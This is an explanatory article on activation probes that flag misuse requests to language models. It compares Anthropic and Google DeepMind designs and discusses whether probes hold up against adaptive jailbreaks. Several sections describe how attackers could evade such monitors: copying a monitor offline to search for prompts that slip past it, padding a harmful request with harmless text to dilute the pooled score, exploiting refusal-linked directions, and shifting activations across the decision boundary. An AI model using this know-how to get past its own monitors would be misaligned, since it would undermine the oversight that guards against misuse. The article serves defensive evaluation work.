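# Activation probes against adaptive jailbreak attacks, and the human red-teaming needed to validate them

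## What activation probes are and why adaptive attacks matter

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and returns a score for some property of that text. Developers use probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Training a model to refuse such requests does not reliably stop determined users, so developers also monitor the traffic. The monitor can be a second language model that judges each conversation (an external classifier), but one about as capable as the first could double the cost of the service (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe adds very little cost because the model has to compute the probe's inputs anyway to answer.

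Activation probes clearly take little compute to run, but it is much harder to establish whether they still work when people try to defeat them.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens and then doing a further calculation on each vector separately. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but after several layers its vector following "the river" differs from its vector following "a loan from the", because the layers have mixed in the context. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to calculate probabilities for the next token.

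An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A prompt of n tokens therefore produces n activations at each layer, each with d numbers, where d runs into the thousands in large models. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. A probe can also use several layers, with their activations joined end to end into one longer vector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this option for Anthropic's probes.

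### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. To find w and b, developers collect texts labeled "harmful" (1) or "harmless" (0), run the language model on them, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores are as close as possible to the labels. The language model does not change. Developers then pick a threshold τ, and the probe flags any input that scores above it.

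Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (1.0, 2.0, 0.8), and training had produced w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1.0. The sum is 1.5 − 1.0 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the input. If a user rewords the same request and the activation becomes (0.2, 2.0, 0.3), the sum is 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −1.1. The score falls to about 0.25, and the request passes.

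Nothing in the formula guarantees that two wordings with the same meaning land on the same side of the threshold. Training makes it likely for wordings that resemble the training examples. A user cannot set the activation directly, but does choose the text, and through the text has some indirect control over h. (A real probe produces a score at every token, so developers also need a rule for pooling the scores into one verdict.)

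### Thresholds and the two errors

A probe's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. The invented counts below are for a probe that scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Miss rate |
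|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 8% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 12 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 40 | 40% |

Real traffic contains a much higher proportion of harmless requests than this test does, which makes the middle row a worse compromise than it may appear. If a service handled a million requests a day and 100 of them were harmful, the probe would catch 88 of the harmful ones at a threshold of 0.5, but it would also flag about 20,000 harmless ones. At 0.9, it would flag about 1,000 harmless requests and catch only 60 harmful ones.

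Developers who plan to deploy a probe therefore put most of the weight on false positives. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates across several datasets. False positives on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless requests that look like attacks a weight of 2. With these weights, raising the false-positive rate on an ordinary-traffic dataset by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate on an attack dataset by more than ten points. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. Another common approach is to fix the false-positive rate and then compare miss rates. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) hold the false-positive rate at 1% for every monitor they compare. A miss rate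 means little without the corresponding false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer out of the model and also get past the monitor. If the model complied with 30 of 100 attempts and the monitor missed 12% of those, about 4 attempts in 100 would succeed. This calculation assumes that wordings that overcome the model's refusals are no better than others at evading the monitor, but a capable attacker looks for wordings that do both. The literature also uses the term loosely. Aremu and colleagues use "ASR" for the share of harmful responses that evade detection, which leaves out the attempts that the model refused.

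A probe that misses few individual attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If it misses 2% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past it, unless the provider acts on the other flags first.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies it as a "direct prompting attack", which means the system's own user carries it out through ordinary queries.

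Anthropic's work concentrates on universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed harmful information. The paper considers a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long and dangerous technical process. Such a person cannot check whether an answer is correct, needs help at many steps, and gets little use out of generalities. A single harmful answer therefore helps them little, whereas a strategy that works on nearly every question gives them something close to a model with no safeguards.

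The threshold for a universal jailbreak differs between studies. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same definition but word it as "a majority of target queries". A strategy that gets the model to answer six questions out of ten is universal under that wording but probably not under the original. Any claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore needs to include how many questions a jailbreak had to answer and in how much detail.

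### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, developers run a classifier on previously collected attacks that were not designed against it. To design an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence or feedback from it.

Aremu and colleagues define adaptive attacks more narrowly and formally. An attack is adaptive to a family of monitors if the attacker queries some member of that family and uses the resulting score or decision to generate or select the attack. That member need not be the deployed monitor and can be a home-made copy. Under this definition, an attacker who repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the model's refusals is adapting to the model but not to the monitor. This distinction is easy to overlook because such attacks can be elaborate and defeat the model's refusals while revealing very little about the probe.

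Kramár and colleagues include a test set called "adaptive red teaming", but it belongs with the fixed tests because its prompts were written without feedback from the probe. A language model rewrote each harmful request in a single attempt. An earlier version told the attacking model whether it had succeeded, but the team found that this was not significantly better and dropped it. The prompts are still useful as a hard and unfamiliar test.

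Adaptive attacks also differ in what the attacker knows or can observe. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge, including the probe's w and b. These are useful only with the language model's weights, which are needed to compute h. With both, the attacker can privately compute the score of any prompt and work out which changes would lower it. Few real users of a closed commercial model have this access. The main reason to study the white-box setting anyway, given by NIST, is to test a system against the worst case.

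Other attackers learn only the probe's decisions. They submit a prompt, see whether the service blocks it, and try again. A service that cuts off flagged answers reveals the probe's decision each time, but attackers learn nothing if the service only logs the flag for later review. Aremu and colleagues call access to the monitor's outputs "black-box". NIST uses the term more broadly, for attackers who have little or no knowledge of the system, whether or not they can query it.

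The weakest adaptive attacker knows only the published method. Aremu and colleagues call this "no-box" access. Such an attacker can still take a similar model, build a similar monitor, search offline for prompts that get past it, and then try those prompts on the real service. If the deployed monitor is a publicly available model, the copy is exact, so any prompt that gets past the copy also gets past the original. For a probe on a closed model, the copy is only approximate, and developers have to measure how well attacks carry over.

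### Why security research demands adaptive tests

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the standard statement of the norm. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system err, typically images with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers had proposed many defences against these, and others had quickly broken most of them. Carlini and colleagues attributed much of this failure to how the defenders had tested their own work.

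Their argument rests on the difference between average and worst cases. Let L be 1 when a classifier f errs on an input x with true label y, and 0 when it does not. The two quantities are then

average case: E[ L(f(x), y) ]

worst case: E[ max over allowed x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

where E is the average over inputs and x′ ranges over the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Applied to a probe and a set of harmful requests, the first quantity is the miss rate. The second is the share of requests for which at least one usable rewording escapes. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of the first. No sampling procedure gives the second, and an exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it by attacking as hard as they can. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap with a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a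 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an adversary who is looking for it may go straight there.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack was a good one. Existing attacks were developed against existing defences, and may fail against a new one for reasons that an informed attacker could easily fix. Carlini and colleagues write that "defending against non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient," and they regard tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. They also hold that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that the secret is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. It is doubtful that a probe's weights meet that standard.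 Retraining a probe takes little compute, but a new probe trained on the same data and the same model may well miss much the same attacks.

Findings from images may not fully carry over to commercial chatbots, whose users have far less access than the attackers in that literature. Carlini and colleagues ask for a stated threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) and accept that a defence against outsiders with no direct access to the model calls for a different evaluation from a worst-case study. Limited access changes which adaptive attacks a developer should run, but the developer should still run some. Text is also harder to defend than images in one respect, because a prompt does not have to stay close to any original and only has to get the help the attacker wants.

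Attempting an adaptive evaluation does not show that a defence is robust. By 2020, such evaluations had become standard for defences against adversarial examples. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 recently published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluation.

### Human red-teaming and the open question

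NIST defines red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In human red-teaming, people carry out the attacks so that developers learn of weaknesses before misusers do. Sharma and colleagues used human and automated red-teaming for different purposes. They invited 405 people to attack their system, set them ten harmful questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks, which they used to train their classifiers. Automated testing is easy to repeat and can cover many variations, but in this form it starts from techniques already described. People can notice something odd in how a system responds and build a new approach around it. The two kinds overlap, since skilled red-teamers also use automated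 tools.

Attacks written by humans are not always adaptive. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes that need little compute did well on a test set that included prompts from human red-teamers. The red-teamers had been attacking other models and had no knowledge of the probes or access to them, so their prompts amounted to a fixed test. The Anthropic team said it had not tested adaptive robustness, which "would be required before real world deployment".

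Google DeepMind has since put probes into production, and the 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers attack a complete system that combines a probe with external classifiers. We don't yet know how much of such a system's resistance comes from the probe, or what attacks people would still have to try before a developer could rely on it.

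## How a misuse-detection probe is built and deployed

To build a probe, developers choose the training texts, the layers to read, a rule for combining token scores, and a threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind made most of these choices differently. Both got better results when they paired the probe with a language model, so an attacker may have to get past that model too.

### Training data

Anthropic's training texts are mostly synthetic. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a classifier should allow and block. In their chemical-weapons example, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse harmful requests writes prompts for all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers.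 Another model filters out accidental refusals. The team then varies the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into the formats of known jailbreaks.

The allowed categories are meant to limit false positives. If every chemistry text in the training data were harmful, a classifier could learn to flag all chemistry. The list also makes updating easier, since developers can add a new threat and generate new texts. They can use the same texts to train an external classifier or a probe.

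For their 2025 probes, Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 such prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues trained on whole exchanges and replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a large external classifier. The two kinds of label gave similar results, and about a quarter of the data was enough. A probe trained on another classifier's outputs may also learn that classifier's mistakes.

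Google DeepMind used much less data to train its cyberattack probe. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts had collected and labelled, 1,206 harmless prompts, and 41 synthetic conversations that become malicious over several turns.

A probe trained on synthetic texts can learn to react to particular words instead of the property it is meant to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) worked on the related task of detecting conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. Their first synthetic texts relied too much on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They generated about 8,000 examples, according to their shorter account of the work. They also trained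 a simple word-counting classifier and removed the texts it sorted most confidently. The finished probe still flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency", and stopped flagging it when they removed the word.

### Which layers to read

Developers who read a single layer, as Google DeepMind does, must choose which one. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, by repeatedly training probes on part of their data and testing them on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that in Anthropic's early experiments, probes worked about equally well right up to the final layer.

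The 2026 Anthropic probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. If each of the L layers has d activations, the probe's weight vector has L × d entries, compared with d for a single-layer probe. Cunningham and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate using every layer, and did consistently worse with fewer. Google DeepMind has not tested all-layer probes on its task, so it is unclear how much its single-layer probes would improve if they used every layer.

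Whether a probe reads one layer or all of them also affects how developers can train it. Kramár and colleagues save the activations to disk, which lets them try new probe designs quickly. With all layers, moving the saved data takes longer than computing it again, so Anthropic runs the language model during training and fits several probes at once to the new activations. Even with a single layer, training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones. They preferred to train on short prompts and look for a way of combining token scores that would still work on long ones.

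### From token scores to one decision

Let s_t be the probe's score for token t. In the linear probe, s_t is either the logit w·h_t + b or its sigmoid. Kramár and colleagues also use probes that first pass each activation through a small neural network. A pooling rule turns the n token scores into one score.

The simplest rule is the mean:

score = (1/n) Σ s_t

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, all of which score 0.02 except for a run of eight that score 0.9. The mean score is (1,992 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.9) / 2,000, or about 0.024. If those eight tokens also scored 0.02, the mean would be 0.020, so no practical threshold separates the two prompts. A user could produce the same effect by surrounding a short harmful request with enough harmless text.

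An exponential moving average (EMA) puts most of its weight on recent tokens. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues train a mean probe as usual but pool its scores differently when they use it:

E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

score = max over t of E_t

The probe uses α = 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments. In the example, the average is 0.02 before the run, then rises to 0.46, 0.68 and 0.79, and reaches about 0.90 at the eighth token. It then falls, but the probe keeps the maximum.

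The maximum of rolling means works similarly, with a fixed window of T tokens:

score = max over i of (1/T) Σ s_t, summing from t = i to t = i + T − 1

The result depends heavily on the window length T, which McKenzie and colleagues set to 40 tokens and Kramár and colleagues set to 10 by default. The table shows each rule's result for the example and for a second prompt in which only one stray token scores 0.9.

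| Pooling rule | Eight tokens in a row at 0.9 | One token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 10 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Peak EMA, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Highest single token | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u)

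The product v·h_t is the token's score, and a_t is its share of the total weight. Larger versions add up several such pairs, called heads. The pooled score is still an average, so a very long prompt can dilute it. Suppose q·h_t is higher by 6 for the eight suspicious tokens than for all the others, which gives each of them about 400 times the weight of any other token. In the 2,000-token prompt, the eight together receive 62% of the weight, and the pooled score is about 0.56. In a 200,000-token prompt, they would receive under 2%, and the score would fall to about 0.03. Kramár and colleagues saw this problem in practice. Their ordinary attention probe missed most attacks in long prompts unless they trained it on long prompts too.

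Rules that take a maximum avoid dilution, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each position in a harmless text had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 2,000-token text would trigger the probe about 18% of the time. Some of the max-based probes that Kramár and colleagues tried flagged a large share of harmless long prompts. They settled on a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they kept rely on maxima.

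No aggregation rule is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention aggregation judged the stakes of a conversation better than the maximum or rolling means, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A misuse probe has to detect a harmful request that may be only a line or two long, which favours the maximum or a rolling mean.

### Setting the threshold

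The threshold has to suit the pooling rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the peak EMA in the table would flag the run of eight tokens, but the rolling mean over 40 tokens would not. In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for most of their comparisons so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the weighted error described earlier on texts outside the training and test sets. They also train every probe design from 100 random starting points and keep the version with the lowest weighted error on those texts.

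A threshold chosen on ordinary chats may not give the same false-positive rate on other kinds of input. Long documents are the obvious concern for max-based rules, for the reason just given.

### Judging an answer as the model writes it

The Google DeepMind probes and Anthropic's 2025 probes read only the user's prompt. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request because some answers look harmless on their own. It produces a new score at every token, so the service can stop an answer partway through.

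Training is harder because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and the label does not show where the harm starts.

Anthropic made two changes to the usual training method. The first is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/16)(z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))

Averaging the probe's scores over a window of tokens means that one odd token has little effect. It also causes a short delay, since the average needs several harmful tokens before it rises. Performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and fell with much shorter or longer ones. In deployment, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window because it requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

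The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. An ordinary loss would count every position equally. Anthropic's version gives more weight to positions where the probe's score is high:

loss = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u/τ)

Here y is the label and p is the predicted probability that the exchange is harmful. The log loss ℓ is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. The temperature τ controls how much extra weight high scores get, and Anthropic set it to 1.

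Two training exchanges can share the same harmless opening, after which one continues into harmful instructions and the other stays harmless. If every token has equal weight, the probe is trained to label the identical opening "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. This pushes its prediction for the opening towards a probability of 0.5, which is too high because nothing harmful has appeared yet. A probe that predicts this would be likely to stop harmless answers.

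The weights solve this, as two invented examples illustrate. In the first, a harmful exchange has 100 opening positions with a logit of −4 and 20 harmful positions with a logit of +4. Developers want this behaviour, but equal weighting gives a loss of about 3.35, nearly all of it from the opening. Anthropic's weights give the opening less than 0.2% of the total weight, so the loss is about 0.02. In the second, a harmless exchange has 119 positions at −4 and a single false alarm at +4. The loss is about 0.05 with equal weighting and about 3.9 with Anthropic's weights. The higher loss is appropriate for a system in which one flag ends the answer.

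Weighting by confidence in either direction would wrongly penalise a confident "harmless" score during the opening. Sharma and colleagues had previously trained their external output classifier on the highest score so far, which also matches how a streaming system behaves. Under that rule, only the highest-scoring token affects training, which can make training unstable, so they introduced the rule gradually. For the probe, the smoothed and weighted loss worked better than either version of the earlier method.

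The new loss may have a weakness of its own. In a harmful exchange, the probe can achieve a low loss by recognising the most obvious harmful passage, and recognising the others lowers the loss only slightly further. This matters only if the obvious passage is absent.

### Computing costs

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation, so an all-layer probe needs about 2 × L × d operations per token, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of values in each layer's activation. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, an all-layer probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

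Their figure for the probe assumes 46 layers of width 4,096. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers of width 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, still less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's computation. McKenzie and colleagues' own probes read one layer and need about a millionth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

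Attention pooling also takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues show that the system doesn't need to recalculate the weights of all earlier tokens whenever a new token arrives. For each head, it can keep a running total of exp(q·h_t)·(v·h_t) and another of exp(q·h_t), and divide the first by the second.

These comparisons assume that obtaining the activations requires no extra computation, which is true only if the main model computes them anyway. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues also tried a probe that appends a question about harmfulness to the prompt and reads the activation at the end. The main model has to process the added text, which they estimated increases its computation by about 3%, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for the EMA probe. The two probes performed about equally well.

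### Cascades and ensembles

A cascade uses the probe on all traffic and a costlier classifier on a small part of it. With f as the share of harmless traffic that goes to the second stage, the 2025 study gives the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Harmful traffic is rare enough to leave out. The first stage only selects traffic for closer review, so it can flag far more harmless traffic than a classifier that blocks users directly.

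The simplest design treats every input the probe scores below a threshold as harmless and lets the second stage decide the rest. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a prompted Gemini model. This system had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In theory, a developer with a fixed budget could do slightly better by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse detection because attackers could resubmit a prompt until the random choice let it through.

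McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases closest to the median probe score to the larger model and average its score with the probe's. That suits their test sets, where half the texts were high-stakes. In real traffic the median conversation would almost certainly be harmless, so a deployed version would need a different cutoff.

An ensemble of two classifiers averages their scores, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the gain from combining them, so the measured gain may be somewhat too high.

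Anthropic's production system combines the two designs. A linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit for these escalated exchanges is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's logit were 1 and the classifier's −3, the combined logit would be −0.8, or a probability of about 0.31. With a classifier logit of 2, it would be 1.45, or about 0.81. The external classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, even though the probe has slightly more than half the weight. The probe's logit also determines whether the external classifier runs, so an attack that lowers it makes that classifier less likely to run and reduces the final score if it does.

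The table gives the computing cost of four Anthropic systems, with the oldest set to 100.

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One external exchange classifier | 150 |
| Small external classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 3.5 |

Newer models and better engineering account for much of the drop from 150 to 27.8. The last drop comes mainly from the probe. In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with more than three-quarters used by the first stage. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth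 of what it was.

### What a test has to cover

An attack on Anthropic's production design succeeds only if the model gives the harmful answer and, throughout that answer, either the probe's score stays below the escalation threshold or the combined score stays below the blocking threshold. Testing the probe alone covers only some of these conditions. When the whole system stops an attack during a test, testers can tell which part was responsible only if they recorded the score at each stage.

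The probe's miss rate also depends on how it is used. A standalone classifier that may flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations needs a much higher threshold than a first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic. For a cascade, the relevant miss rate is the one at the escalation threshold, because the external classifier never receives the exchanges the probe misses and so cannot correct those errors. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues warned that a cascade could do well on a fixed test and still be weak if attackers could easily avoid triggering the first stage.

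The software around the classifier also matters. During red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Testing the classifier's scores would not have revealed this bug.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. The all-layer probe that Anthropic analysed in most detail used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the production probe uses those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results from the first help predict how the second will perform, but developers still have to test the system they deploy.

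## Reasons in principle to expect or doubt robustness

Developers cannot test every possible prompt, so they predict how a probe will handle new attacks partly from arguments about how probes work. The main argument for optimism is that a disguised request helps an attacker only if the model can still understand it.

### Why a disguise may not hide a request

A language model's answer depends on the prompt only through the activations, so two prompts that produced identical activations at every layer from the last token onwards would get the same answer. When a model correctly answers a disguised harmful question, some information about that question must therefore be present in its activations. A probe starts with the information the model has already extracted, whereas an external classifier has to decode the disguise from the text alone.

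This advantage is greatest when the external classifier is a smaller model than the one it protects. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some encoded questions that defeated Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model on which Anthropic's external classifier is based. An external classifier may still flag text it cannot decode if it is trained to treat unfamiliar encodings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this by putting attempts to teach the model new ciphers in the forbidden category.

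The argument shows only that the activations contain the content of the question. A misuse probe also has to detect that the content is harmful, and a model could understand a question about a dangerous substance but represent it as ordinary chemistry.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a harmfulness signal in three small open models. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, after the fixed formatting that follows each request, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then added the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests to the activations of harmless ones. The models began to answer that these requests could cause harm, which suggests that the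 difference encodes harmfulness. Adding the equivalent difference for refusal generally did not have this effect.

Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, as the optimistic argument predicts. But persuasive rewordings sometimes led the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. A simple detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal caught between 42% and 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, an external classifier with 8 billion parameters, caught at most 18%. The activations were useful, but the detector still missed at least a quarter of these attacks, even though none of them targeted it. The team fitted it on only 200 examples, so a probe with more training data might do better.

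*HARC* (2026) hypothesizes that the harmfulness signal also persists while the model writes its answer, even if the prompt has already overcome its refusals. If so, a probe that reads the answer could still catch a request that looked harmless in the prompt.

### The probe may read the wrong direction

Probing began as a diagnostic method. Kramár and colleagues recount that researchers used it to learn what information a linear formula could extract from a model's activations, and at which layers. A successful probe showed that some direction in the activations separated the texts in the researchers' collection. For a probe to work as a misuse monitor, that direction must also work on texts that people have written to evade detection.

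Suppose only two numbers in an activation matter. The first is high for dangerous content and the second is high for blunt wording. In the training data, both numbers are +1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless text. Standard training then gives them equal weight, say w = (1, 1) with b = 0. A dangerous request in very indirect wording might have the activation (1, −1.5). Its score is −0.5, so the probe doesn't flag it at a threshold of 0.5. A probe with w = (1, 0) would have caught it, because the first number is as high as in the harmful training texts, but nothing in the training data favoured that probe.

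Real probes can fail badly on unfamiliar texts. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) detected malicious inputs with over 98% accuracy on texts like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on texts from other sources. Some scored near zero, misclassifying almost every text. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. More varied training texts should help, but developers may need to vary the subject as well as the wording, since Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for harmfulness differs between categories of risk.

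A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They had the model process conversations in which one speaker made increasingly strange claims. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions on the topic of the conversation reversed, so that false answers scored as true. This happened even though the training data included examples meant to make the classifier robust to a simpler kind of reversal. An "ethics" direction also reversed in a simpler test without those extra examples.

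Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained mostly on short exchanges could lose accuracy in long conversations for a reason unrelated to pooling. However, they did not study misuse probes, and their conversations changed what the model would say about the topic, which a request for technical help may not do.

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) also raised the concern that probes might hold up worse than external classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. A prompt that changes how the model processes a request also changes the probe's only input. To get past an external classifier, the same prompt must also work against a separate set of weights. The danger is greatest if the probe has learned to detect refusal instead of harmfulness, because any jailbreak that suppressed refusal would then lower the probe's score too. This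 can happen if the training set is carelessly built, since models refuse most plainly harmful requests, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. But the probe's use of the model's own activations also restricts the attacker, because a prompt that badly disrupts them may spoil the answer.

### How far small changes can move the score

The probe's boundary is the set of activations whose score exactly equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the distance from an activation h to the boundary is

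distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The three-number example from the first section had w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and a total of 1.1. The length of w is about 2.55, so the distance is about 0.43. Changing the three numbers by −0.25, +0.08 and −0.34 would bring the activation to the boundary.

With thousands of numbers, each one has to change much less. If an attacker could shift every number by up to e in whichever direction lowers the score, the total would fall by e × Σ|w_i|. Take a w of length 1 with 4,096 entries of equal size. Each entry must be 1/64 or −1/64, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. The total therefore falls by

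4,096 × e × (1/64) = 64e

Cunningham and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard deviation of 1 before training their 2025 probes. On that scale, a shift of e = 0.05 per number is small, but it lowers the total by 3.2. A total of 2 would fall to −1.2, and the score would drop from 0.88 to 0.23.

If the shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.05. A probe could therefore handle thousands of ordinary rewordings and still fail on one that somebody had searched for. The figure of 64e is the largest possible shift in the total for a w of length 1. If nearly all the weight were on a single number, the total would move by only about e. For an all-layer probe with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, the maximum would be about 434e.

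These calculations assume that the attacker can set the activations, but users can choose only tokens. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study activation steering, in which someone with access to the model adds a vector to its activations. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points. Under assumptions about the model's design and its random starting weights, the authors prove that steered activations almost surely match none of these points. Even a vector chosen to match some prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. They conclude that successfully steering a model does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

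The proof rules out only exact matches, but any activation on the harmless side of the probe's boundary is enough for an attacker. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts. Nearly all are nonsense, but the attacker needs only one that preserves the request and lowers the probe's score enough.

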